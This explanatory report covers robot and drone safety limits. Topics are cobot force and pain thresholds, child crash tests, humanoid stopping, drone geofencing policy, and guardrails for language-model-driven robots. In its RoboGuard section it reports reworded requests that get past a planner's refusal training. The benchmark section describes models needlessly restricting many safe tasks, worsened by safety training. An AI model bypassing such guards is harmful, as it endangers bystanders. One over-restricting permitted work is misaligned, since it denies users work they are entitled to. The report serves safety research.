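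If a person's head is already against a wall, it cannot recoil, and the safe speed for a robot arm falls to about 0.075 metres per second. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes brief impacts from sustained pressure but has no separate speed formula for a trapped body part. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating a separate speed limit for this case, which seems right wherever the arm works near a wall, a table or another machine.

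The rule for the robot's mass often overestimates the effective mass, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, but in some arm positions it underestimates the mass and permits too high a speed. Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the company that installs the robot has to measure contact forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues expect these measurements to raise engineering costs even for simple installations. They also expect that separation monitoring or a fence will often suit faster jobs better.

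### How far to trust the pain thresholds

Many of the force limits never had a strong basis. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022) that the specification's limits for blunt contact are preliminary estimates from older literature. To replace these estimates, they tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using a hand-cranked probe for slow pressure and a pendulum for impacts.

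Their results cast doubt on the doubling rule. For blunt contact, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as under slow pressure, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body part. Doubling the slow-pressure limit therefore sets the impact limit too high for some of them.

The choice of percentile matters even more. ISO/TS 15066 is supposed to keep contact below the onset of pain, yet its pressure limits are set at the 75th percentile of recorded pain thresholds, so about three in four people would feel pain at or below such a limit. Behrens and colleagues used the same percentile for their proposed limits. In their model, half of people feel pain from slow pressure on the forehead by about 60 newtons, but the proposed limit is 110 newtons. A limit that nine in ten people would find painless would be about 19 newtons in the same model.

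An average over men and women can also hide a large difference between them. Men could take nearly twice as much slowly applied pressure on the breastbone as women before it hurt. The proposed breastbone limit of 80 newtons is for a workforce that is 70% male. For women alone, the same model gives a limit of about 51 newtons.

Going by these numbers, the limits seem better at preventing injury than at preventing pain. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force at which pain begins, and their own tests injured nobody. They ask whether limits based on pain make robots needlessly slow, and suggest that standards bodies consider limits based on injury. Those could be reasonable for trained adults who have agreed to the risk. For the public, pain limits set at a lower percentile would be easier to defend, though they would make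 many robots too slow to be useful.

Research on pain thresholds would benefit from larger and more varied samples. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found that its results differed considerably from earlier studies because each study set up the contact differently.

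The face and neck need particular care. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 40 newtons for slow pressure on the jaw muscle, well below the specification's 65 for the face. Doctors advised them not to test the neck muscle because an impact there could affect vital nerves, so the neck limit is an estimate based on the temple. The 28 places did not include the eyes. The 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

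The method does not cover sharp tools. When pressure sets the limit, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed, so a robot with a narrow-fingered gripper has to move considerably slower. But the experiments used probes with rounded edges, so their results do not support calculating a limit for a needle or a knife. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface. If the job needs a sharp tool, the installer has to cover it or keep people away from it.

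### Children and robots that move about

The Mainz volunteers were adults, and the factory standards protect workers. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobile robot into crash-test dummies to find out what happens when it hits a child. The robot weighed 60 kilograms, or 133 with a dummy passenger. The child dummy represented a three- to five-year-old weighing 15 kilograms.

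Paez-Granados and Billard tested how badly a robot could injure a child in a collision. At 3.1 metres per second (about 11 km/h), a blow to the head carried a 14% risk of serious injury. For a blow to the chest, the risk was 32%, or 51% when the robot carried a passenger. At 1.5 metres per second or less, they found no significant risk of serious injury to the head or chest. They conclude that keeping the impact speed below 1.5 metres per second, or covering the robot in absorbent material, can bring the risk below 5%.

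That conclusion doesn't cover every injury measured in the trials. The adult dummy's shin had a 15% chance of fracture at 1.5 metres per second and an 8% chance at 1.0. A collision can also knock a person over, and in half of the 14 child trials, hitting the ground would have caused a serious head injury. Falls were dangerous at both low and high speeds. A speed cap therefore needs to be combined with a requirement that robots detect people and avoid hitting them.

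In the same study's simulations, increasing the robot's mass above 20 kilograms made little difference to the risk of head injury, which suggests that weight limits above that level would do little to prevent such injuries. A rubber covering reduced the standard measure of the risk by up to 93%.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is the traditional last resort for a factory robot, because the machine then coasts or brakes to a standstill. A walking humanoid falls over if its power is cut, because it needs working motors and balancing software to stand still. Its safe state therefore depends on the controller that may have failed. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap.

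The Siemens team built a small work cell to locate the gap precisely. A Unitree G1 humanoid picked up and put down one-inch cubes beside a conveyor, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone broke the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to halt and stand balanced until a person reset the system. The design also made the robot stand still if the wireless link failed.

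Engineers can use existing methods to assess each step until the stop command leaves the safety controller, but they have no such method for the last step, in which balancing software on an ordinary computer stops the robot. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the whole chain can be certified. Their robot also had a laser-based obstacle stop, but they left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

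A robot in the middle of a step may also be unable to stop at once. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a safe-stoppable envelope, the set of states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable stand with both feet on the ground. A trained monitor predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, so that it can intervene while there is time. Ding and colleagues object that this kind of monitor gives a probability, not a guarantee that an inspector could certify. That is a fair objection, but a measured probability is still better than no evidence.

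Rules for humanoids should therefore require a controlled stop from any point in the stride, and tests should include stops at the worst point in the stride. The rules should also allow for the stop failing, because a robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres away when it topples, well beyond the 1.09 metres calculated for the arm.

### Standards for humanoids and home robots

Companies are already promoting humanoids that work without fences. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics unveiled one in September designed to work close to people. But there is no finished standard yet that an outside body could use to test how such a machine balances and stops. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, notes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active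 control.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged or wheeled industrial robots that could become unstable without power. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these machines and ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, so its requirements can still change. According to *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. A second part, on installation, will follow.

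Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO 10218-2 similarly excludes household products, service robots that the public can reach, and any hazard that arises when the public has access (ISO, 2025). A humanoid that is safe enough for a warehouse under these standards could still be unsuitable for a home with a toddler.

For home robots, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. A broader standard is still at the early, working-draft stage. It would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, including robots for people of any age or ability, according to *ISO/WD 25874*, a listing by Albania's standards body, DPS. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation's general requirements will apply in the meantime.

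China may act sooner and more strictly, because it is planning mandatory standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government guideline that aims to reach that number by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. Under the ethics proposal, a humanoid would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The ministry is consulting on whether to start these projects, so no force or speed limits exist yet.

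### Injuries and lawsuits

Recent legal claims involve robots in public places, where the factory standards do not apply. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman has sued Starship Technologies, saying that one of its delivery robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as an attendant in a university parking garage. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) adds that a New Jersey man plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly hit him while he was on his bicycle.

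No court has yet upheld these allegations, and a handful of claims cannot show how often robots hurt people. Estimating that requires a count of injuries and the hours or distance the robots travelled. A regulator that allows such machines on pavements could require operators, as a condition of the permit, to report both, along with the speed at impact and whether the person fell.

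## Limiting where drones may fly

A drone's sensors can't detect where an airport's protected airspace begins, so to keep the drone out, software has to calculate its position and compare it with a map of closed areas. A robot arm needs no such map to limit how it moves near people, because its own sensors measure how close they are.

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, introduced the best-known geofence in 2013, when it began blocking its drones from flying near airports. Neither US nor European law required the blocks, and by the end of January 2025 DJI had replaced most of them with warnings. US and EU regulators have since proposed new drone rules, but none would restore the blocks.

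### How a geofence works

A receiver on the drone calculates its position from satellite signals. The software then checks whether that position, including height, falls inside any zone on a stored map. If it does, or soon will, the software either warns the pilot or blocks the flight. Only blocking is a machine-enforced limit, and it can mean keeping the motors off inside a zone or stopping the drone at the edge.

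The last step is to let people who have permission to fly in a restricted zone unlock it. A DJI guide for app developers (2018) explains how an app can fetch the zones around a drone and let authorised users unlock some of them.

A drone has to start braking before it reaches a boundary. Suppose it flies straight at the boundary at 15 metres per second. If the software takes half a second to react, the drone covers 7.5 metres in that time, and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 22.5 metres. With 5 metres added for error in the satellite position, the drone must begin to stop 35 metres before the boundary.

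That margin also closes airspace over neighbouring land. If the software applies it on every side of a square site 300 metres across, the closed strip around the site has about half the site's area. Software that accounts for speed and direction can make the strip much narrower for a slow drone or one flying past.

### How each step can fail

Satellite signals are weak and bounce off tall buildings, so a drone's calculated position can be wrong by more than the margin allows. The signals can also disappear. The designer then has to choose between grounding the drone, which makes it useless indoors or under a bridge, and letting it fly without the limit.

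Maps go out of date. DJI told users to connect the flight app to the internet and tap "Update" to receive its 2025 changes. A map updated this way can miss a closure that officials announced an hour ago, especially in a remote valley with no phone signal, where wildfires often burn. Official maps may also not be ready for software to use. The common map from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, shows test data from only Ireland and Spain and carries a notice not to plan flights with it.

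Blocking works only on drones that have the function. Someone who builds a drone from parts can leave it out, and a determined owner may look for a way to disable it. People who intend harm have the most reason to do either, so the limit is least effective against them.

Unlocking can fail by letting in the wrong person, or by keeping out the right one until it is too late.

### Why DJI stopped blocking flights

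DJI extended its blocks after some embarrassing incidents. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company banned flights in the Washington area, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. Leswing (2015) reported in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* that drones flew close to airliners at New York's Kennedy Airport three days in a row that August. A bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States stalled in Congress the same year.

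In November, DJI (2015) announced a new version called GEO. It added live information on temporary closures, including those for forest fires and stadium events, and let users unlock some zones if they identified themselves.

The limits were first relaxed in January 2024, in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. In the United States the change took effect on 13 January 2025. Former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones" based on official data, which pilots could enter after an alert.

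DJI (2025) gave several reasons for removing the blocks. It had introduced them when consumer drones were new and formal rules were sparse, but aviation authorities had since published their own zones. It also said that operators bear the final responsibility for a flight, and that authorities could now use Remote ID, a radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position that works like a number plate. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* reproduces a reply to critics in which DJI added that US regulators had had more than ten years to mandate geofencing and had chosen other measures. IDGA's *DJI Removes Key Flight Restriction Solution in US* reports that the company denied the change was a response to American politics.

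The point about official zones is a good reason to replace a private map, since one that differs from the official map blocks lawful flights in some places and can lead pilots to think closed airspace is open in others. But DJI could have kept blocking flights using the official data. The appeal to responsibility is weaker, because a press operator is also responsible for working safely, and the law still requires a guard on the press.

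In its reply, DJI also described GEO as a tool for education and "not an enforcement" tool. That description is hard to reconcile with a system that kept drones on the ground until the company agreed to unlock them.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was among the critics. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Tom Adams of DroneShield told Commercial UAV News that incidents would "most certainly" increase. An article in Commercial UAV News also disputes that Remote ID can do the same job as geofencing, because some versions have technical limits and owners of older drones may not comply. DroneShield has a commercial interest in the argument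 because it sells equipment for detecting and stopping drones, but the point about older drones is reasonable.

### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a Canadian Super Scooper, a water-dropping aircraft that was fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision damaged a wing and temporarily put the aircraft out of service.

This accident happened four days before DJI ended its blocks in the US, so that change did not cause it, although people often mention the two together. If anything, the accident is evidence against the old system, which was supposed to include temporary closures for fires. It isn't clear whether the closure had reached this pilot's app.

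The accident also showed a weakness in relying on Remote ID instead. The drone weighed less than 250 grams, and pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones that light. Engadget reported that this one may not have been broadcasting, and that the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means.

Even a working Remote ID broadcast would not have stopped the drone. At 15 metres per second it covers a kilometre in just over a minute, so police with a receiver could probably identify the pilot but could not reach them in time. Remote ID deters people who expect to be caught, so it would not deter someone who doesn't realise the airspace is closed.

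### Whether incursions increased

No one seems to have published a count of drones entering closed airspace before and after DJI's change, in either Europe or the United States. The most relevant evidence is older, from 2018, when researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tracked DJI drones around Florida airports. They found that 6.8% of flights went above 400 feet and that some came dangerously close to approach paths. According to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, they concluded that geofencing was largely ineffective unless it strictly restricted flight.

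This suggests that the warnings DJI now relies on do little, but the evidence is weak. The lead author told AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the sample was fairly small and possibly unrepresentative. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the drone pilots who flew near runways knew about the danger.

European data could still give a better answer, because the change reached different countries at different times. If blocking worked, incursions should have risen in Belgium, Germany and France in early 2024, but not until that summer in Estonia and Finland. The comparison should use drones tracked by sensors, because public sightings are unreliable. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, maintains that many of the drones reported near European airports in late 2025 were planes or stars.

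The number of penalties can't replace this count, because it rises when an agency looks harder for violations, even if pilots behave no worse. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) reported that in 2025 it fined drone operators and suspended or revoked licences for flights in restricted airspace and near emergency crews.

### The American proposal for a legal boundary

In 2016 Congress told the FAA to let the owners of certain sites, such as refineries and amusement parks, ask for restrictions on drones overhead. The agency published its proposal in May 2026 and had not issued a final rule by early December.

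The proposal by the FAA (2026) would let the operator of a fixed site in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors apply for a restriction by showing that the site needs one for safety or security. The restricted airspace would generally run from the ground to 400 feet and stay within the property line, according to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026). A stricter version, lasting five years, would cover sites facing a credible threat. Drones could enter that airspace only with permission from both the responsible government agency and the FAA.

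Both versions are legal designations that would not physically stop a drone or give the site new authority to put up an electronic barrier or interfere with an aircraft. The FAA expects law-abiding pilots to stay away, which would help police tell lawful flights from suspicious ones. The agency estimates that if more than 9,000 sites took part, the restrictions would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or at most about $3,400 per site.

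The standard restriction would be difficult to enforce with a hard geofence because it has exceptions. Flights under several sets of FAA rules, including Part 107, which governs most commercial use of small drones, could still cross the site if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time. The drone's software cannot determine from a satellite position and a map which rules a flight comes under or whether the pilot has notified the site. Without a verified permission for each flight, it would block many lawful flights.

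### Warnings and registration in Europe

European law requires geo-awareness, which the operating rules on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's online law collection, define as a function that detects a possible breach of an airspace limit and alerts the pilot. Since January 2024, as DJI noted when it began its European change, drone makers have had to let users download and display the official zones. A new technical standard, CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), treats geofencing as optional and covers how it should interact with the flight controls.

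In February 2026, after a series of airport closures, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* promised stricter rules. Unmanned Airspace's *European Commission proposes radical overhaul of the European Union’s C-UAS capabilities* lists the main ones, which are due by the end of September. Operators of drones above 100 grams would have to register, and those drones would need Remote ID. A drone would also be unable to take off until someone had entered an operator number.

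The take-off block is an interlock, like the guard on a press, but it checks who is responsible for the drone, not where it is going, so a registered pilot could enter their number and then fly towards a runway. The block would make careless pilots easier to trace and might make them more careful. But a number alone cannot prove that the person flying is the one who registered.

The Commission said it would issue non-binding guidelines on protecting critical infrastructure, which would cover the use of geofencing, and would assess the technical conditions for functions that could stop "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas. It did not promise to require geofencing. Space War reports that the eventual aim is for software to block drones from mapped zones.

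EASA circulated draft text for the new rules in June, but the Commission had not adopted the package by early December. According to DroneXL, the first changes could apply from mid-2028 and the full framework from 2031 at the earliest.

Britain lowered its threshold for registration and training from 250 to 100 grams on 1 January 2026, which extended these requirements to an estimated half a million more pilots. Weight thresholds also affect what companies build. When Japan exempted drones under 200 grams, DJI used a smaller battery to sell a 199-gram version there of a drone that weighed 249 grams elsewhere. A regulator that sets a threshold should therefore expect many drones to weigh slightly less, and ask whether a drone of that weight can damage an aircraft, as one under 250 grams did in the Los Angeles collision.

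China goes further than Europe or the United States. Its mandatory safety standard for smaller civil drones, GB 42590-2023, requires an electronic fence.

| Measure | What keeps a drone out of a closed zone | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DJI's original geofence | Software, unless the user unlocks the zone | Mostly withdrawn in 2024 and 2025 |
| EU geo-awareness | The pilot's response to a warning | In force |
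| EU operator number | The pilot's fear of being traced | Draft |
| Remote ID | The pilot's fear of being traced | In force, with gaps below 250 grams |
| US site restriction | The pilot's knowledge of the law and fear of a penalty | Proposal |

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Measures that rely on the pilot assume that somebody is paying attention to the flight. This becomes less realistic when one company flies many drones over long distances. In the United States such flights generally need individual waivers, and the FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, to make them routine. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. The FAA missed it, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, and the rule remained with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

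The main dispute is about moving aircraft, which a map of fixed zones cannot show. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

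AOPA's position seems right on safety grounds, because the pilot of a small plane may be unable to see a drone in time to give way. The objection is that sensors able to spot an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position add weight and cost, which could make some useful flights uneconomic.

A hard geofence is easier to justify for these drones than for a hobbyist's because the company operating them can keep its maps current and arrange permissions in advance. The person supervising the flight may also be too far away to notice that the drone has strayed.

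### Careless pilots, hostile pilots and rescue crews

Geofences mainly prevent mistakes by drone operators. The EU had more than two million registered operators at the end of 2024, about 20% more than a year earlier, so at least one in six had been registered for less than a year.

Suppose that 100 drones a year enter the airspace around an airport, 80 by mistake and 20 on purpose. If 70% of the accidental flights involve a drone with a working geofence, and the geofence's map is correct 90% of the time, it stops about 50 of them. It stops none of the deliberate flights, which then make up 40% of those remaining. Police still have to deal with all 20, but they have fewer accidental flights to distract them.

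Geofencing every consumer drone would do little to protect infrastructure companies from hostile flights, which need a different response because an attacker can choose a drone without a geofence. Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) describes power companies and other operators that want to defend their own sites, some of which have asked for authority to shoot drones down. Reuters interviewed more than 30 executives, officials and experts and found that the technology for stopping drones was maturing faster than the rules on who may use it.

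Geofences hinder some people who have good reasons to enter closed zones. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response and infrastructure inspection among the work that routine long-distance flights could transform. Much of this work takes place where a geofence would be, such as over a wildfire or a power station. Under DJI's old system, a fire service had to apply to the company to unlock its drones. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, from a Colorado state website, provided a template letter that included an assurance that the agency's pilots held FAA certificates.

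That paperwork is a nuisance for an inspection planned weeks ahead, but during a search in freezing weather, even an hour's delay could be fatal. Rescue services therefore need standing permission that works without an internet connection. Site owners need something similar, since they may fly over their own sites more often than anyone else.

Given these drawbacks, drones should be blocked from flying in only a few kinds of places. Runway approaches should be included, because a careless flight there could bring down an airliner and few people have a reason to fly there. Active fires should be included too, if drones receive closures quickly and fire crews are authorized to fly in advance. A warning is probably enough around most other sites, because a stray drone would do less harm and a block would stop more legitimate flights. The aviation authority should provide the map, and the law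 should require the blocks, since DJI was able to withdraw a voluntary system with a software update.

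## Limiting robots that act on instructions in ordinary language

A geofence works because a drone's position and the edge of a closed zone can both be expressed as numbers. Many hazards around a household or hospital robot can't be defined that way. A robot can move slowly, press gently and stay inside its permitted area, and still pour bleach into somebody's drink or park in front of a fire exit. To prevent that, the machine has to recognise what an object is and who is nearby, and predict what its action would lead to.

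### From a sentence to a movement

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language often divide the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a pair that Google DeepMind released in July. A reasoning model takes the request, observes the room and plans the steps. A vision-language-action model then uses camera images to turn each step into motor commands. When someone asks a humanoid running these models to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

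The reasoning model controls the robot's motors indirectly, by calling an action model or navigation software that developers have registered as a tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar design in which the model makes exactly one call per turn. Separate software carries out the call, and the model receives the result before it makes the next one. Since every action passes through that software, a designer can put a check there that the model cannot bypass.

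A limit can act at four points along the way.

| Where the limit acts | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Put bleach in his drink" | An innocent request that is dangerous in this particular room |
| Plan | A series of steps that ends in front of a fire exit | A hazard missing from the robot's map, or a sound step carried out badly |
| Motion command | An arm moving too fast or leaving its zone | What the arm is holding |
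| Motor | Too much force | What the movement is for |

Engineers can specify and test the lower two with the speed, force and separation limits used for factory robots, but those limits apply in the same way whether the robot is handling bleach or lemonade. The upper two can take meaning into account, but only as accurately as a model interprets it.

The same movement can be harmless or harmful depending on the scene. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is safe into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A filter that only checks the request for forbidden words would miss the difference. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, uses the example of a hot cup of coffee, which a robot should not hand to a child.

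### Rules in words, with a model as judge

A developer can set such a limit by writing rules in ordinary language and having a model judge each instruction against them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a list a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The developer puts the constitution at the start of the text the model reads.

Suppose someone tells a hospital robot to wait by the east door until a nurse arrives, and the east door is a fire exit. The judging model receives the constitution, a camera image, a sentence of context ("You are a hospital delivery robot") and the instruction, and must determine whether the instruction violates the constitution. If the image shows the exit sign and a rule covers emergency routes, the model should flag a violation, give a reason, cite the rule and propose a fix, such as waiting across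 the corridor. In an example from the paper, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on, cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated most of their rules automatically. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices, had one model suggest a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and had another edit the picture. The first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the unsafe ones. In a further step, they searched for situations in which a rule gave a bad result and amended the rule. For example, a robot forbidden to injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

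The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of test questions that also draws on US hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched 1,140 human labels 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% of the time with the constitution that ranked highest overall. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is lower because it averages the 87.7% with the result of a test that instructed the model to swap good and bad.

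The gain of four percentage points is modest, and part of it may come from the wording of the question. The model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was "undesirable", which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule. Longer constitutions were not clearly better. The top-ranked one has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, but a two-line constitution about what a good person would do, amended once, reached 88.8% in the ordinary test. The long one did much better when the model was told to swap good and bad, because specific rules depend less on the model's own values.

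Even at 87.7% accuracy, about one verdict in eight differs from the human label. The figure also combines missed and false interventions, so a regulator can't tell from it how often the robot would do something dangerous and how often it would refuse something harmless.

In a live trial over video, the system let a user cut a banana and objected when a hand was on the chopping board. On another occasion, it objected to cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would confine most robots to one room, although a care home might want that restriction.

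Sermanet and colleagues also sketched a separate, guarded "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. They tested a second model as a checker but did not build the whole system. They say their constitutions are not meant for uses that need safety guarantees.

### Rules turned into logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a University of Pennsylvania system that uses a language model to interpret rules but not to enforce them. The designer first supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a list of the robot's abilities. While the robot works, the language model uses those rules and a map of the places and objects the robot has found to write constraints for the current scene. It writes them in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen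 over a series of steps. The model is not given the user's request, so the wording of the request cannot affect the constraints.

For the hospital robot, a suitable constraint would be:

always (if the robot goes to the east door, it eventually goes somewhere else)

Ordinary software then checks the plan step by step, starting in a state that could be called "clear". Going to the corridor keeps the software in that state, and going to the east door moves it to "blocking the exit". The plan to wait by the door ends in "blocking the exit", so it fails. A plan that continues to ward 3 returns the software to "clear" and passes. RoboGuard withholds a failed plan and sends the safety constraints instead.

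A cruder constraint, "never go to the east door", would also stop the robot from blocking the exit, but it would prevent every delivery that passes that way. The language model chooses between the two constraints, and Ravichandran and colleagues found that constraints involving time were among those it missed. They prove that the software always enforces the constraints it receives, but not that those constraints are the right ones.

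An earlier system, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), also enforced temporal-logic constraints on robots run by language models. Ravichandran and colleagues object that such methods require someone to list the constraints by hand, which is impractical in places the designer has never seen.

Researchers tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a person. They phrased each in ten ways and tried them in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 runs per method. The planner, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, complied with plainly worded requests only 1.3% of the time without RoboGuard. When requests were worded to get past the model's training to refuse, it complied 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it.

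On a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks, as it had in simulation. But these tasks were easy, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, and there were few of them. A guard that wrongly refuses one safe task in ten, on average, would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

The results also depend heavily on the language model's settings. In the office simulation, the share of unsafe plans that got through rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. An approval should therefore cover one model with specific settings, and lapse when either changes.

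### Checking while the robot acts

A robot's plan can become dangerous partway through, for instance if a child walks into the kitchen while the robot is carrying a hot pan. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* proposes a software layer, separate from the model, that checks whether each action is permitted before it starts, monitors it as it happens, and can interrupt it, undo it or call a person.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Filters modelled on robot constitutions and on RoboGuard did equally well at that stage. When conditions changed during the task, the robot always carried on unsafely without the layer, but did so in only 22.2% of cases with it. The layer detected 61.3% of violations that arose during execution, while the filters detected none because they had already finished running. These figures are good evidence for continued monitoring, but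 a simulation cannot show how well the layer would detect a real child.

### What current models get right and wrong

The most informative recent test is in *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave 16 existing models 1,632 tasks in generated scenes. Some tasks used a single picture and others a sequence of two to eight. The model could proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call for a person. An answer counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the hazard where there was one and proposed a workable next step.

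The table gives some of the results, with single pictures first and sequences second.

| Model | Fully correct | Harmful requests accepted | Safe tasks needlessly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 0% / 0% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 0.4% / 1.3% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model for robots | 19.6% / 9.6% | 24.8% / 83.5% | 26.1% / 1.8% |
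| Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model | 37.3% / 13.1% | 18.0% / 13.9% | 1.9% / 47.4% |
| The same model after safety training | 52.2% / 27.4% | 0% / 0% | 17.4% / 71.9% |

Leading models now almost never agree to a plainly harmful request, so unnecessary restrictions on safe tasks have become the larger problem. A robot that restricts 42% of safe tasks would do so about eight times in a day of twenty safe requests. Some of these restrictions are mild, since the figure includes unnecessary questions and precautions as well as refusals.

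Safety training can make a model's excessive caution worse. After Cui and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 40,000 examples, it accepted no harmful requests but restricted 71.9% of safe tasks in the sequences. It also handed over to a person 55.6% of the failures it could have fixed itself.

Recognising a hazard is also easier than responding to it safely. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed an inadequate response 27.1% of the time even after it had identified the danger and chosen the right kind of response. A robot might see that a knife is pointing at someone and still hand it over unsafely.

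Robots that must work without an internet connection may have to rely on a small onboard model, so the gap between large and small models matters for them. A manufacturer should not be able to cite a large model's score for a robot that runs a small one. The generated scenes are also a limitation, because real camera images contain glare, clutter and partly hidden objects.

According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the company's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a reasoning model refuses tasks that break its operating constraints, triggers a protective stop, keeps infeasible tasks away from the action model and asks for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu report that the company's latest reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear.

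That is useful as an extra precaution, but a slow or mistimed stop could still be dangerous. When the same model had to identify when something happened in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A person walks about 1.5 metres in that time. Robots should therefore still rely on a separation limit with its own sensors and a known reaction time to stop for people.

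### When the robot misreads the room

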